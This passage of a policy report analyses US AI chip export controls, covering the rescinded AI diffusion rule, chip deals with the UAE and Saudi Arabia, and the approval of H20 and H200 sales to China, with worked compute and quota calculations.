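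BIS exempted all open-weight models. It knew of none above the threshold, and it judged that the benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, because there would be little reason to steal them. The control would therefore have narrowed as open-weight models improved. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones in December 2026, so the control would have covered little more than the latest closed models.

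### A large data centre in Poland

An example shows how the limits would have worked together. Suppose a Polish cloud company had wanted 100,000 H100s, as many as xAI had in its new data centre when the rule came out:

100,000 × 15,800 = 1.58 billion TPP

The company couldn't have relied on the small-order exception, because getting that many chips through it would have taken almost 59 years. Ordinary licences wouldn't have been enough either, because Poland's quota for all buyers was 50,000 H100s until the end of 2027. Even if the government had negotiated a doubling, the company would have needed the whole quota.

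It would have had to become an approved operator. The limit for such a company reached 1.5825 billion TPP in the last quarter of 2025, just enough for the plan, and about 320,000 H100s in 2027. To get approved, the company would have had to tell BIS about any business with governments or armed forces in embargoed countries. Under the conditions that BIS set for approved operators, it also couldn't have trained a model above the weights threshold in Poland without separate permission. If the chips reached 30% of their rated speed, as Sastry and colleagues assume, such a run would have taken 39 days:

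10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.3) ≈ 3.4 million seconds ≈ 39 days

An American cloud company could have built the same data centre under a single approval covering all the middle-group countries. It would have needed enough chips elsewhere to stay within the 7% limit:

100,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1.43 million H100s worldwide

The rule therefore allowed the Polish project, but only with Washington's approval and on its terms. The largest American companies would have found such a project easier than a Polish company would. The quota also didn't guarantee that a country would stay below the weights threshold, because one buyer with all 50,000 chips could have reached 10²⁶ operations in about 11 weeks.

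### The case for the rule

*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025) describes compute as leverage that the United States could use to pursue goals that seem to conflict: keeping its lead in AI, managing the security risks and letting other countries benefit. On the podcast, Heim argued that the rule could even reduce paperwork. Before the rule, Microsoft needed a licence for every shipment to a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Under the rule, it could get one approval and build in any middle-group country, which would leave BIS more time to examine the largest projects.

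Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, added that BIS had too few staff to search the world for diverted chips unless it knew where the other chips were, and that a worldwide licence requirement would give it this information. BIS had earlier asked companies about building controls into the chips, but they had shown little interest.

Other supporters were more concerned with the American lead. Anthropic told the government that the framework would help the United States "solidify and grow its global lead" and prevent China from getting powerful AI infrastructure. In its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, called control over compute the most promising way to steer AI power towards America and its allies. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, wanted the government to preserve the lead in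 compute and do more against smuggling (CNAS, 2025).

The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) defended the rule's basic design but found several mistakes. It proposed adding Israel, Switzerland and the whole EU to the favoured group, giving India a larger quota, and dropping the 7% limit, which added little security beyond the 25% limit. It also recommended that BIS cut the small-order exception from 1,700 H100s to about 300, because a buyer could set up several shell companies and get 1,700 through each. These changes would have fit the aim of preventing misuse better than the original rule did, because they treated friendly governments more generously and anonymous buyers more strictly.

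### Objections from companies and allies

Nvidia called the rule an overreach, complained that officials had written it in secret, and warned that it would restrict technology found in gaming computers. Heim replied that the controls on the middle group of countries applied only to data-centre chips, so they wouldn't affect gamers in India or Saudi Arabia. Oracle, which rents out computing power worldwide, wanted the United States to "flood the zone" with American products, as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment. In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, objected to the caps but not to the security standards. He argued that customers who couldn't count on American supply would turn to China.

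These companies had a lot of sales at stake. Patel thought the rule would cost Nvidia money because Western countries didn't have enough data-centre space for all the chips that other countries could no longer buy. But the panel on ChinaTalk doubted some of the protests. Heim noted that companies had a reason to complain loudly just before a change of president, because the next one might cancel the rule. Goodrich recalled that some companies had called earlier controls catastrophic and then told their shareholders to expect no effect. The presenter, Jordan Schneider, found it odd that Amazon, Google and Microsoft didn't support a rule that would burden their smaller competitors more than them.

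The allies' objection had more merit. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members, including Poland and Portugal, were in the middle group, while the other ten were in the favoured one. On the day the rule was published, European Commission members Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič responded that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* points out that the rule divided the EU's internal market. A company could have built a data centre in Spain with few restrictions but would have faced a quota in Portugal, although both countries belong to that market and to NATO.

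BIS had said that it chose the favoured countries because they had safeguards against diversion and companies that would use AI in ways that served shared interests. It didn't name any specific failing in Portugal or Poland. India and Israel complained as well. The rule let countries negotiate larger quotas, but the Carnegie Endowment noted that the rule didn't mention any way to join the favoured group, which made the ranking look permanent.

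### Whether excluded countries would turn to China

The companies' most serious prediction was that countries in the middle group would buy Chinese technology instead. The Carnegie Endowment saw some risk of this if Washington demanded too much. Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thought it was too simple to frame this as a choice between America and China. He suggested that a bloc of middle-group countries might pursue a "Third Way".

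Nobody can test these predictions directly, because the rule never applied in practice. But China could not have replaced American chips on a large scale in 2025 or 2026. Huawei, with about 4% of Nvidia's expected output for 2026, couldn't meet demand in China. A country that wanted 60,000 H100s with a quota of 50,000 would have had little to gain by giving up American chips. Chinese open-weight models were a more realistic alternative, since anyone could download them, but a country would still have needed chips to run them.

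The prediction looks more plausible over a longer period. Governments plan data centres and choose software years ahead, and the rule would have given them a reason to help China build a second source of chips. The Carnegie Endowment also warned that Japan and the Netherlands, although both were in the favoured group, might stop cooperating on export controls for chipmaking equipment if Washington extended strict limits to close allies. That would remove the main obstacle to Chinese chip production.

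### The concentration objection

The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) criticised the rule for limiting whole countries to less compute than one American company had. A quota of 50,000 chips was half the number in xAI's new data centre, and other American companies were planning sites several times larger. Critics could say that if compute is becoming a source of economic and political power, the United States was reserving most of that power for itself and a few allies.

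The comparison overstates the cap, because approved operators could have brought in far more chips than the quota allowed. Three Polish companies with approved status could have had nearly a million H100s between them by 2027. But the quota was very small for everyone else, and BIS fixed it for three years. Nvidia will produce the equivalent of about 23 million H100s in 2026 alone:

50,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 0.2%

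Rhodium Group warned that caps like this might soon become obsolete.

Defenders could reply that compute was already concentrated. Goodrich pointed out that most of the largest AI systems were in the United States when the rule came out. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil in May 2025, the month BIS dropped the rule. Epoch AI's more recent figures cover the AI compute installed since 2022:

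| Location | Share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|
| United States | 72% |
| China | about 10% |
| All other countries | about 18% |

The last row includes the 18 favoured allies, so the middle group had less than 18%, though it contained most of the world's countries. On these figures, the rule would have required less concentration than already existed. American operators would have had to keep half of their computing power at home and three-quarters at home or in allied countries, when 72% of all AI compute was in the United States.

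Later figures also suggest that the rule was not an important cause of concentration. The American share was still close to three-quarters after BIS had gone eighteen months without enforcing the rule. The two estimates measure slightly different things, and companies take years to plan and build a data centre, so this is weak evidence about what would happen over a decade. But the Carnegie Endowment expects the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide, so they can outspend other buyers without help from a quota.

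This reply answers only part of the objection, because the market can change. The Carnegie Endowment calls the American lead fragile because of problems such as grid capacity and permits. If American companies began to build abroad for lack of electricity, the 25% and 50% limits would have started to restrict them, so the rule would have made an existing pattern harder to reverse.

The rule would also have concentrated authority in BIS, which would have decided which companies in about 150 countries could build large clusters and reviewed the quotas every year after 2027. A Brazilian company that could afford 100,000 chips would still have needed the US government's permission to buy them. Defenders of the rule saw this authority as useful leverage, while some of the affected countries saw it as a reason to rely less on the United States.

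### The rescission of May 2025

BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May it announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime, and promised a replacement. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, quotes the Commerce Department's main reason in its legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said that dropping it would help the United States stay at the forefront of AI and maintain its global dominance.

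In the announcement, BIS also said that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS still wanted to keep the technology from adversaries. It didn't claim that terrorists would be unable to misuse advanced models or that smugglers had stopped sending chips to China, and it didn't explain why a control on model weights would fail to prevent theft.

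BIS issued guidance the same day warning that anyone using certain Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend models, risked breaking US export law, with penalties up to imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS assumed companies had designed or made these chips with American technology and without the necessary licences. BIS first said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world broke the law, but soon softened this to a warning about the risk.

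Another document dealt with the use of American chips to train models for Chinese customers. BIS said an exporter or cloud company might need a licence if it knew that the model would support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This requirement was narrower than the diffusion rule, which had restricted the training of very large models for companies outside the favoured group, whatever the models were for. It was also harder to enforce, because it depended on what the supplier knew about a customer's plans.

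The Huawei guidance gave governments in the middle group a reason not to turn to China just as BIS dropped the caps that might have made them do so. In response to the guidance, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of undermining a trade truce the two countries had agreed in Geneva days earlier, and threatened legal action against anyone who helped carry out the American measures. Loosening the controls for most of the world did not calm relations with China, because the guidance increased pressure on Huawei, its leading chip designer.

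With the rule gone, the administration turned to agreements with individual governments, starting in the Gulf that same week. Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* warned that a patchwork of deals could make it easier to divert chips to China. The Carnegie Endowment worried that officials couldn't negotiate dozens of agreements at once, since the Biden administration had needed months to help arrange one between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

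### Eighteen months on the books

A press release can't repeal a regulation, so the diffusion rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS planned to remove parts of it and publish a simpler framework. Chemical Facility Security News reported that BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 (*BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026) but had withdrawn it by mid-March (*BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

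In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked GAO whether the press release was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. The Commerce Department argued that it had done no more than begin a process and explain how it would use its discretion. In its decision of 12 May 2026, GAO accepted that the planned repeal was not yet final, but found that the order not to enforce the diffusion rule was final. That order changed what companies had to do, so BIS should have submitted it to Congress, which would have had the chance to vote it down. GAO also confirmed that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect.

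Companies had to decide whether to follow a rule that was still law but that nobody enforced. Pillsbury, a law firm, described them as left to make their own decisions about the risk. The way BIS dropped this rule, which was for friendly countries, also caused confusion about an older and more important restriction on China, the headquarters test of 2023. As Holland & Knight (2026) explain, the diffusion rule had moved the test to a different section of the regulations, so exporters wondered whether it had been dropped too. The confusion lasted more than a year, until BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the test still applied.

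BIS formally removed most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, in the same regulation that introduced controls on remote access. According to Morrison Foerster, it deleted several licence exceptions and the weights control, but kept two parts:

- An exception lets private companies outside the embargoed countries receive AI chips in order to develop, manufacture or store them. Without it, BIS would have to license many routine movements of chips between factories.
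- The foreign direct product rule keeps its worldwide scope for AI chips, which BIS needs whenever it adds a country to its list.

### Whether anyone answered the misuse argument

The administration rescinded the diffusion rule mainly for commercial and diplomatic reasons. BIS gave those reasons, and they match the complaints of the companies and allies. The administration never published an argument that the rule would have failed to prevent misuse, and some of its later decisions suggest that it was also concerned about misuse. In June 2026 the government required a licence for foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. In November BIS added licence requirements for Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries, citing the risk of diversion. The Carnegie Endowment had predicted in May 2025 that without a general framework, officials would have to chase smugglers from one country to the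 next.

There was a good argument that the rule would have done little against small groups, although BIS didn't make it. The small-order exception allowed any eligible buyer 1,700 H100s a year. That is far too few to train a frontier model quickly, but not to train a specialised one. AlphaFold 2, the protein model, took fewer than 10²³ operations:

10²³ ÷ (1,700 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.3) ≈ 200,000 seconds ≈ 55 hours

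A buyer could have trained a biological model of that size in just over two days without a licence. The rule also did not restrict open-weight models, so a group could have downloaded a general model instead.

The rule was better designed to stop thieves from copying the weights of the strongest closed models. It would have made security a condition of storing those weights in most of the world. A stolen copy could give a state or a terrorist group abilities that it would otherwise have to wait some months to download. Closed models have become much better at cyberattacks since January 2025, so a stolen copy would be more dangerous now than when BIS wrote the rule. Morrison Foerster's list of BIS's November 2026 changes includes no replacement for the weights control.

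## Chip sales to the Gulf

President Trump was touring the Gulf in May 2025 when BIS dropped the diffusion rule, and he used the trip to announce large AI projects with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Both countries are monarchies that have money and energy for data centres, buy American weapons and trade heavily with China. The diffusion rule would have put them in its middle group, with most of the world. Without it, American officials had to decide country by country, and often company by company, how many AI chips to allow and on what conditions.

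### Why both countries needed licences

In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that the US government had begun to require licences for some sales of A100s and H100s to the Middle East. That October BIS extended its licence requirement to more than 40 countries besides China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the package as closing loopholes in the 2022 controls. The requirement covered the UAE and Saudi Arabia because both were in Country Group D:4, a BIS list used to control missile technology. BIS presumed approval for most buyers there, but Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that officials were delaying large orders while they reviewed the security risks.

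Officials feared that chips sent to Dubai, one of the world's busiest trading hubs, could be re-exported to China or Iran. They also worried about G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company founded in 2018. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. G42 had used Huawei equipment and worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI on Covid tests. A partner with such ties could give Chinese companies access to American technology without shipping chips to China. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List.

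### The Microsoft agreement of 2024

G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies gave the US and UAE governments binding assurances about security, export rules and checks on customers.

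This gave Washington an American company to hold responsible if chips went missing, and BIS could punish Microsoft far more easily than a company chaired by a foreign security chief. Later that year BIS licensed chips for a Microsoft-operated data centre in the UAE. According to Axios, the licence required Microsoft to keep out staff from arms-embargoed countries and anyone on the Entity List. BIS took a similar approach in its October 2024 pre-approval scheme for foreign data centres. Export Compliance Daily reported that the scheme also required the host country's government to assure Washington that the technology would be safe.

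In July 2024 the Republican committee chairs Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar asked for an intelligence assessment of G42's links to China before the partnership went any further. The companies had described the assurances only in general terms, so outsiders couldn't judge what would happen if G42 broke them.

### What the governments announced in May 2025

The UAE and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Hancock (2026) writes in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* that it will be the largest facility of its kind outside the United States. Its centrepiece is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts to start running in 2026.

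Reuters reported on a draft agreement that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least until 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies with data centres in the country would get the rest. The official summaries left out these numbers but included a promise that the UAE would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

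Saudi Arabia launched its own company, Humain, the day before Trump arrived. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns Humain, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both. Nvidia said it would sell Humain several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000. In November 2025, during the crown prince's visit to Washington, Humain raised its plan to 600,000 chips, and Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data centre that his company xAI would develop with Humain.

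### What buyers have received

BIS issued few licences for months after the announcements. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the Emirati investments settled first. Microsoft received licences in September 2025 and, unusually, published the amounts. It already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE from the Biden years, and the new licences let it ship the equivalent of 60,400 more as newer GB300s. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 and, as most reports understood it, the same number for Humain.

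These amounts are easier to compare with the gigawatts in the announcements after a conversion. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a programme of about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, according to Hancock:

84,000 kilowatts ÷ 27,000 chips ≈ 3.1 kilowatts per chip

At that rate, G42's 35,000 chips would use about 109 megawatts, roughly a tenth of Stargate UAE's power capacity and a fiftieth of the whole campus's. The full campus would hold about 1.6 million chips. Lennart Heim, who assumed less power per chip, estimated up to 2.5 million.

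| Project or permission | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 gigawatts | Announced May 2025 |
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | Under development, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
| Imports to the UAE | 500,000 chips a year | Reported from a draft |
| Microsoft in the UAE, before September 2025 | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | Installed |
| Microsoft in the UAE, new licences | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | Licensed September 2025 |
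| G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Licensed November 2025 |
| Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Licensed November 2025 |
| Humain's purchase plan | 600,000 chips | Announced November 2025 |
| Humain and xAI | 500 megawatts | Announced November 2025 |
| Humain and Nvidia | 27,000 chips, up to 84 megawatts | First phase due in late 2026, large deployments from mid-2027 |

Only Microsoft's chips from the Biden years are clearly in place. Humain's licence covers about 6% of the 600,000 chips in its plan. Neither government publishes deliveries, and Hancock still wrote in November 2026 that Nvidia "will supply" the chips for Stargate UAE. G42 may already have received many of its 35,000 chips, but its licence shows only how many it was allowed to buy.

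### Keeping Huawei out

David Sacks, then at the White House, was the best-known defender of the Gulf agreements. He argued that the United States would win the AI race if most of the world used its chips and models, and that refusing to sell would push friendly countries towards Huawei. Trump made this official policy in July 2025 with an executive order to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications. The policy continued after Sacks left. Even when the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the controls in November 2026, it said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the United States was committed to the worldwide adoption of its technology for legitimate commercial purposes.

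Buyers come to depend on American technology gradually. A company that buys Nvidia chips writes its programs for Nvidia's software and hires engineers who know it. When the chips age, the company finds it cheaper to buy newer Nvidia chips than to switch to Huawei. The US government must approve each replacement, so it can threaten to withhold the next shipment, but it can't take back chips it has already allowed.

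Huawei was a weak competitor in the short term. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered Gulf and Thai customers a few thousand of its older chips and had not closed a deal. It has since put off selling AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand in China. G42's history also supports a stricter policy than the one Sacks wanted. The company gave up Chinese hardware in 2023 and 2024, when American chips were hard to get and officials were asking about its partners, so the prospect of conditional access to those chips seems to have been enough to persuade it.

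Sacks's argument is stronger over a decade, because Huawei may eventually have chips to export and Gulf governments are choosing their suppliers now. But American companies also depend on the Gulf. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, owns shares in OpenAI and xAI. If the US government wanted to punish the UAE by cutting off chips, it would hurt American companies with money and customers there.

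### What could go wrong in a Gulf data centre

Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, said in May 2025 that nobody had explained how the Saudis and Emiratis would keep the chips from the Chinese Communist Party. Sacks replied to such concerns in June that the chips come in server racks eight feet tall and weighing two tons. He said that nobody could carry one off in a briefcase, and that an inspector could visit a data centre and count them.

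Counting racks is a good check against diversion from a large, known site, but it doesn't show who is using the chips. A Chinese company could rent the chips from abroad without changing the count.

It also does nothing to stop the theft of model weights. To run a model for customers in the region, a company must keep a copy of its weights in the data centre. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy it in less than a quarter of an hour:

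(10¹² × 8 bits) ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

Companies can encrypt a model's weights so that they are readable only inside the processor, but this protection is less reliable when someone has physical access to the hardware. In October 2025, researchers led by Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server's memory extract secret keys using equipment that costs less than $1,000. A foreign spy would have trouble getting that close to a guarded server, but the host government would find it much easier because it controls the police, can put pressure on local staff and could, in a crisis, seize the building.

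The risk of theft depends on which models the companies keep in the Gulf. OpenAI or Microsoft could run older models in Abu Dhabi and keep their strongest ones in the United States, although that would make the site less valuable. Thieves can also attack American data centres, but in an autocracy the government itself might steal the models or let another government do it, and no independent court or newspaper would be likely to expose the theft.

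Dario Amodei objected to the Gulf projects on the broader ground that authoritarian governments could use control over AI's supply chain to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. He wrote this in a message to Anthropic's staff, which Wired published in July 2025, explaining why the company opposed large training clusters in the Middle East but would now seek investment from the region. He evidently thought a minority shareholder had less power over AI than a government with the chips on its territory.

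### The safeguards and their enforcement

Under the reported draft, American companies would own four fifths of the chips sent to the UAE. This is a safeguard because those companies must obey US export law wherever they operate. The Commerce Department also attached security and reporting requirements to the November 2025 licences for G42 and Humain, but it didn't publish those requirements, and US law keeps most licensing information confidential. Outsiders therefore can't check, for instance, whether G42 has to report its cloud customers or how often anyone inspects its buildings.

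BIS has an export control officer in the UAE and says it works closely with the local authorities. The officer covers far more than AI chips, since the UAE is a transit point for all kinds of sensitive goods. There is no public record of a penalty against G42, Humain or an American operator in the Gulf over these chips. This could mean that the safeguards are working or that nobody has looked hard enough.

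The matching investment condition keeps Gulf projects from drawing capital away from American ones, but it has no effect on security in Abu Dhabi. In July 2026 BIS put Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. That is far above official statistics for direct investment, so it probably includes other holdings and promised investments. No public account matches each data centre in the UAE with one in America, so nobody outside the two governments can tell whether the condition is being met.

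Critics also questioned the motives behind the agreements. In May 2025 World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company partly owned by the Trump family, announced that MGX would use World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance. Democratic senators saw a conflict of interest. The White House denied there was one, and nobody has shown that either deal was a condition of the other.

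### Who would control the compute

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States or China, and sales to the Gulf spread some of it to other countries. The reported Emirati allowance would be a large amount even for Nvidia, which Epoch AI expects to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026:

500,000 ÷ 5,900,000 ≈ 8%

But G42's fifth would be less than 2% of Nvidia's output, and American companies would own the other four fifths. The sales would change where the chips are much more than who owns them. They would also help the largest American companies grow, by giving them electricity and capital they might not find as quickly at home. That is a drawback for anyone who worries about a faster race, because it lets the leading developers build sooner.

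Very few people would control the chips that Gulf companies get. Sheikh Tahnoon and Crown Prince Mohammed chair the main companies and hold some of the highest offices in their states. Neither country has an elected legislature that could restrain them. American officials told the New York Times in 2019 that the Emirati government used ToTok, a messaging app linked to G42, to spy on its users, which ToTok denied. BIS cited the surveillance of citizens when it restricted exports to China in 2022, but it didn't discuss surveillance in the UAE when it relaxed the controls on that country in 2026.

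The concentration objection therefore supports neither a ban on sales nor unlimited sales. A ban would leave more compute in the United States, mostly with the same few companies, while unlimited sales would create new centres of power that are less accountable than the existing ones. Anyone who wants compute to be widely held has more reason to supply universities, public bodies and smaller companies in many countries, and the Gulf agreements did little for those groups.

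### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against targets across the Gulf. Amazon reported in March that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the UAE and that another strike had damaged one in Bahrain. Customers lost service. These were ordinary cloud facilities, but a large AI cluster would be as hard to hide and more expensive to replace.

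The attacks weakened the practical case for building in the region. An operator can move some customers to another country when a site fails, but it can't easily move a training run that uses tens of thousands of chips. If American companies put a large share of their compute in Abu Dhabi, Iran could damage the American lead with relatively cheap weapons. The attacks pose less danger of misuse, because a destroyed chip gives nobody a new capability.

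The war with Iran strengthened the political case in Washington for selling chips to the UAE. On 10 July 2026 the US government loosened its controls on exports of AI chips, military equipment and satellites to the country (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). BIS wrote that the UAE had played a key role during the campaign. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presented the new access as a reward, and ServerNews relayed a similar account from the Wall Street Journal. The UAE's help against Iran is a reason to think it will stay on America's side, but it is little indication of how well G42 can protect a model's weights.

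### The UAE's list of approved companies

BIS made the change in a final rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It moved the UAE out of D:4 and into A:5, a group of close partners that qualify for more exceptions from licensing. According to Ata (2026), in *Major US boost for UAE*, no other Arab country has that status. AI chips remained a special case. A buyer in the UAE still needs a licence unless it and all the end users are on an approved list:

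- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors.
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Companies outside the list, including American ones such as Anthropic, would have to apply, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. MGX isn't on the list either, but BIS said it intended to look favourably on licence applications involving it. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* contrasts the rule with press coverage that described the goods as simply licence-free.

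The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS expects the two companies to become American by then or apply again, but it did not explain what becoming American would involve. Moving their legal headquarters to the US would give US authorities more power over them, but the owners and most of the chips could remain in Abu Dhabi.

BIS set no maximum number of chips for the approved buyers, and the reported limit of 500,000 a year does not appear in the regulation. It expected about 50 fewer licence applications a year, which it valued at $950 in saved paperwork, but it would also lose about 50 chances to examine a sale before it happened. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). That could be true if BIS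 used the time saved to inspect data centres, but the rule contains no new inspection programme.

Emirati investors benefit as well. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) notes that the change reduces their obligation to notify the committee that reviews foreign investments in the United States for security risks. The US government had asked the UAE for more investment, but would now automatically receive advance notice of less of that investment.

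### What changed for Gulf buyers in November 2026

When BIS formally removed the diffusion rule in November 2026, it restored the earlier licence requirement for Country Group D:4, as Morrison Foerster explain. Saudi Arabia was still in that group. The practical change was small, because BIS had been enforcing the requirement for D:4 countries all along, according to the Federal Register text of July. Until November, however, the legal basis for the requirement was the worldwide licensing that BIS then deleted.

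Humain therefore still needs licences for its chips, and so do American companies that build in Saudi Arabia. BIS exempted American buyers from its new licence requirements for Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries, but not from the requirement for Country Group D:4, which includes Saudi Arabia. For example, xAI can import chips to Abu Dhabi without a licence but needs one for its project with Humain.

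The UAE had left D:4 by then, but its approved companies must still meet BIS's remaining licence requirements for particular end uses and end users, including the November control on rented computing power. G42 or Microsoft would need a licence to provide Chinese companies with computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H100s from a data centre in Abu Dhabi. BIS also warned that it might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. The UAE could now lose the status it has gained, so the threat gives Washington some of the leverage that Sacks had promised.

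Officials settled the dispute over Gulf sales through agreements between governments, followed by individual licences for Saudi Arabia and a list of trusted companies for the UAE. They wrote no general rule on how another country, such as Qatar or Kuwait, could get the same treatment. Congress did not vote on either agreement. When Jensen Huang briefly left Nvidia in November 2026, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the Gulf deals would survive because they rested on commitments between governments. A later president could still change the deals as easily as Trump replaced Biden's policy.

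## Allowing H20 and H200 sales to China

In July 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 AI chip to China, three months after stopping those sales. In December it also approved sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip that Nvidia had never been allowed to sell there. Supporters expected the sales to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while opponents expected them to give China the computing power it lacked. Both sides paid less attention to the Chinese government, which rejected most of the chips.

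### The H20, stopped in April and allowed in July

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the 2023 licence thresholds. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) puts Nvidia's revenue from the chip at $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024. After DeepSeek released R1, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy more H20s to run DeepSeek's models.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for chips and supplies it could no longer use. The final charge was $4.5 billion, because the company found other uses for some of the materials. According to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, Nvidia also couldn't ship a further $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next.

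In July the Commerce Department said it would grant licences after all. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. President Trump said he had first asked for 20%, and defended the decision by calling the chip obsolete. The legal basis for the payment was unclear, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. At the end of August, Nvidia told investors that the government had still not published a regulation on the payment.

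By then Beijing had begun to discourage purchases. Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* recounts that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July over alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20. That month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack", and described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. The Financial Times later reported that Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting and that this helped turn officials against the H20.

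Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, a tiny fraction of its earlier sales. Brookings incorrectly writes that Nvidia never sold any after the July reversal.

### The decision on the H200

Nvidia next hoped to sell China a reduced version of Blackwell, its newest generation of chips. Trump refused in November 2025, then announced on 8 December that approved Chinese customers could have the H200 instead. By TPP, it is much the stronger chip of the two he had now allowed:

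15,800 ÷ 2,370 ≈ 6.7 times the H20

Jake Sullivan, who in 2022 had set the goal of the largest possible lead, told the New York Times that the decision was "nuts". Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, pointed out that Trump had won a trade truce from Xi Jinping in October without offering any chips, and seemed to have received nothing in return when he allowed the sales six weeks later.

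The administration's defence was that the United States would sell older chips and keep the newest for itself. This works only if the older chips are much worse. Nvidia advertised Blackwell as 30 times better than the H200 at running models, but Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) breaks that number down. A factor of 2 came from letting Blackwell use 4-bit numbers, which few developers could yet exploit fully. Another 3.5 came from comparing it with badly connected H200s, and 2.5 from ignoring Blackwell's higher price:

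30 ÷ (2 × 3.5 × 2.5) ≈ 1.7

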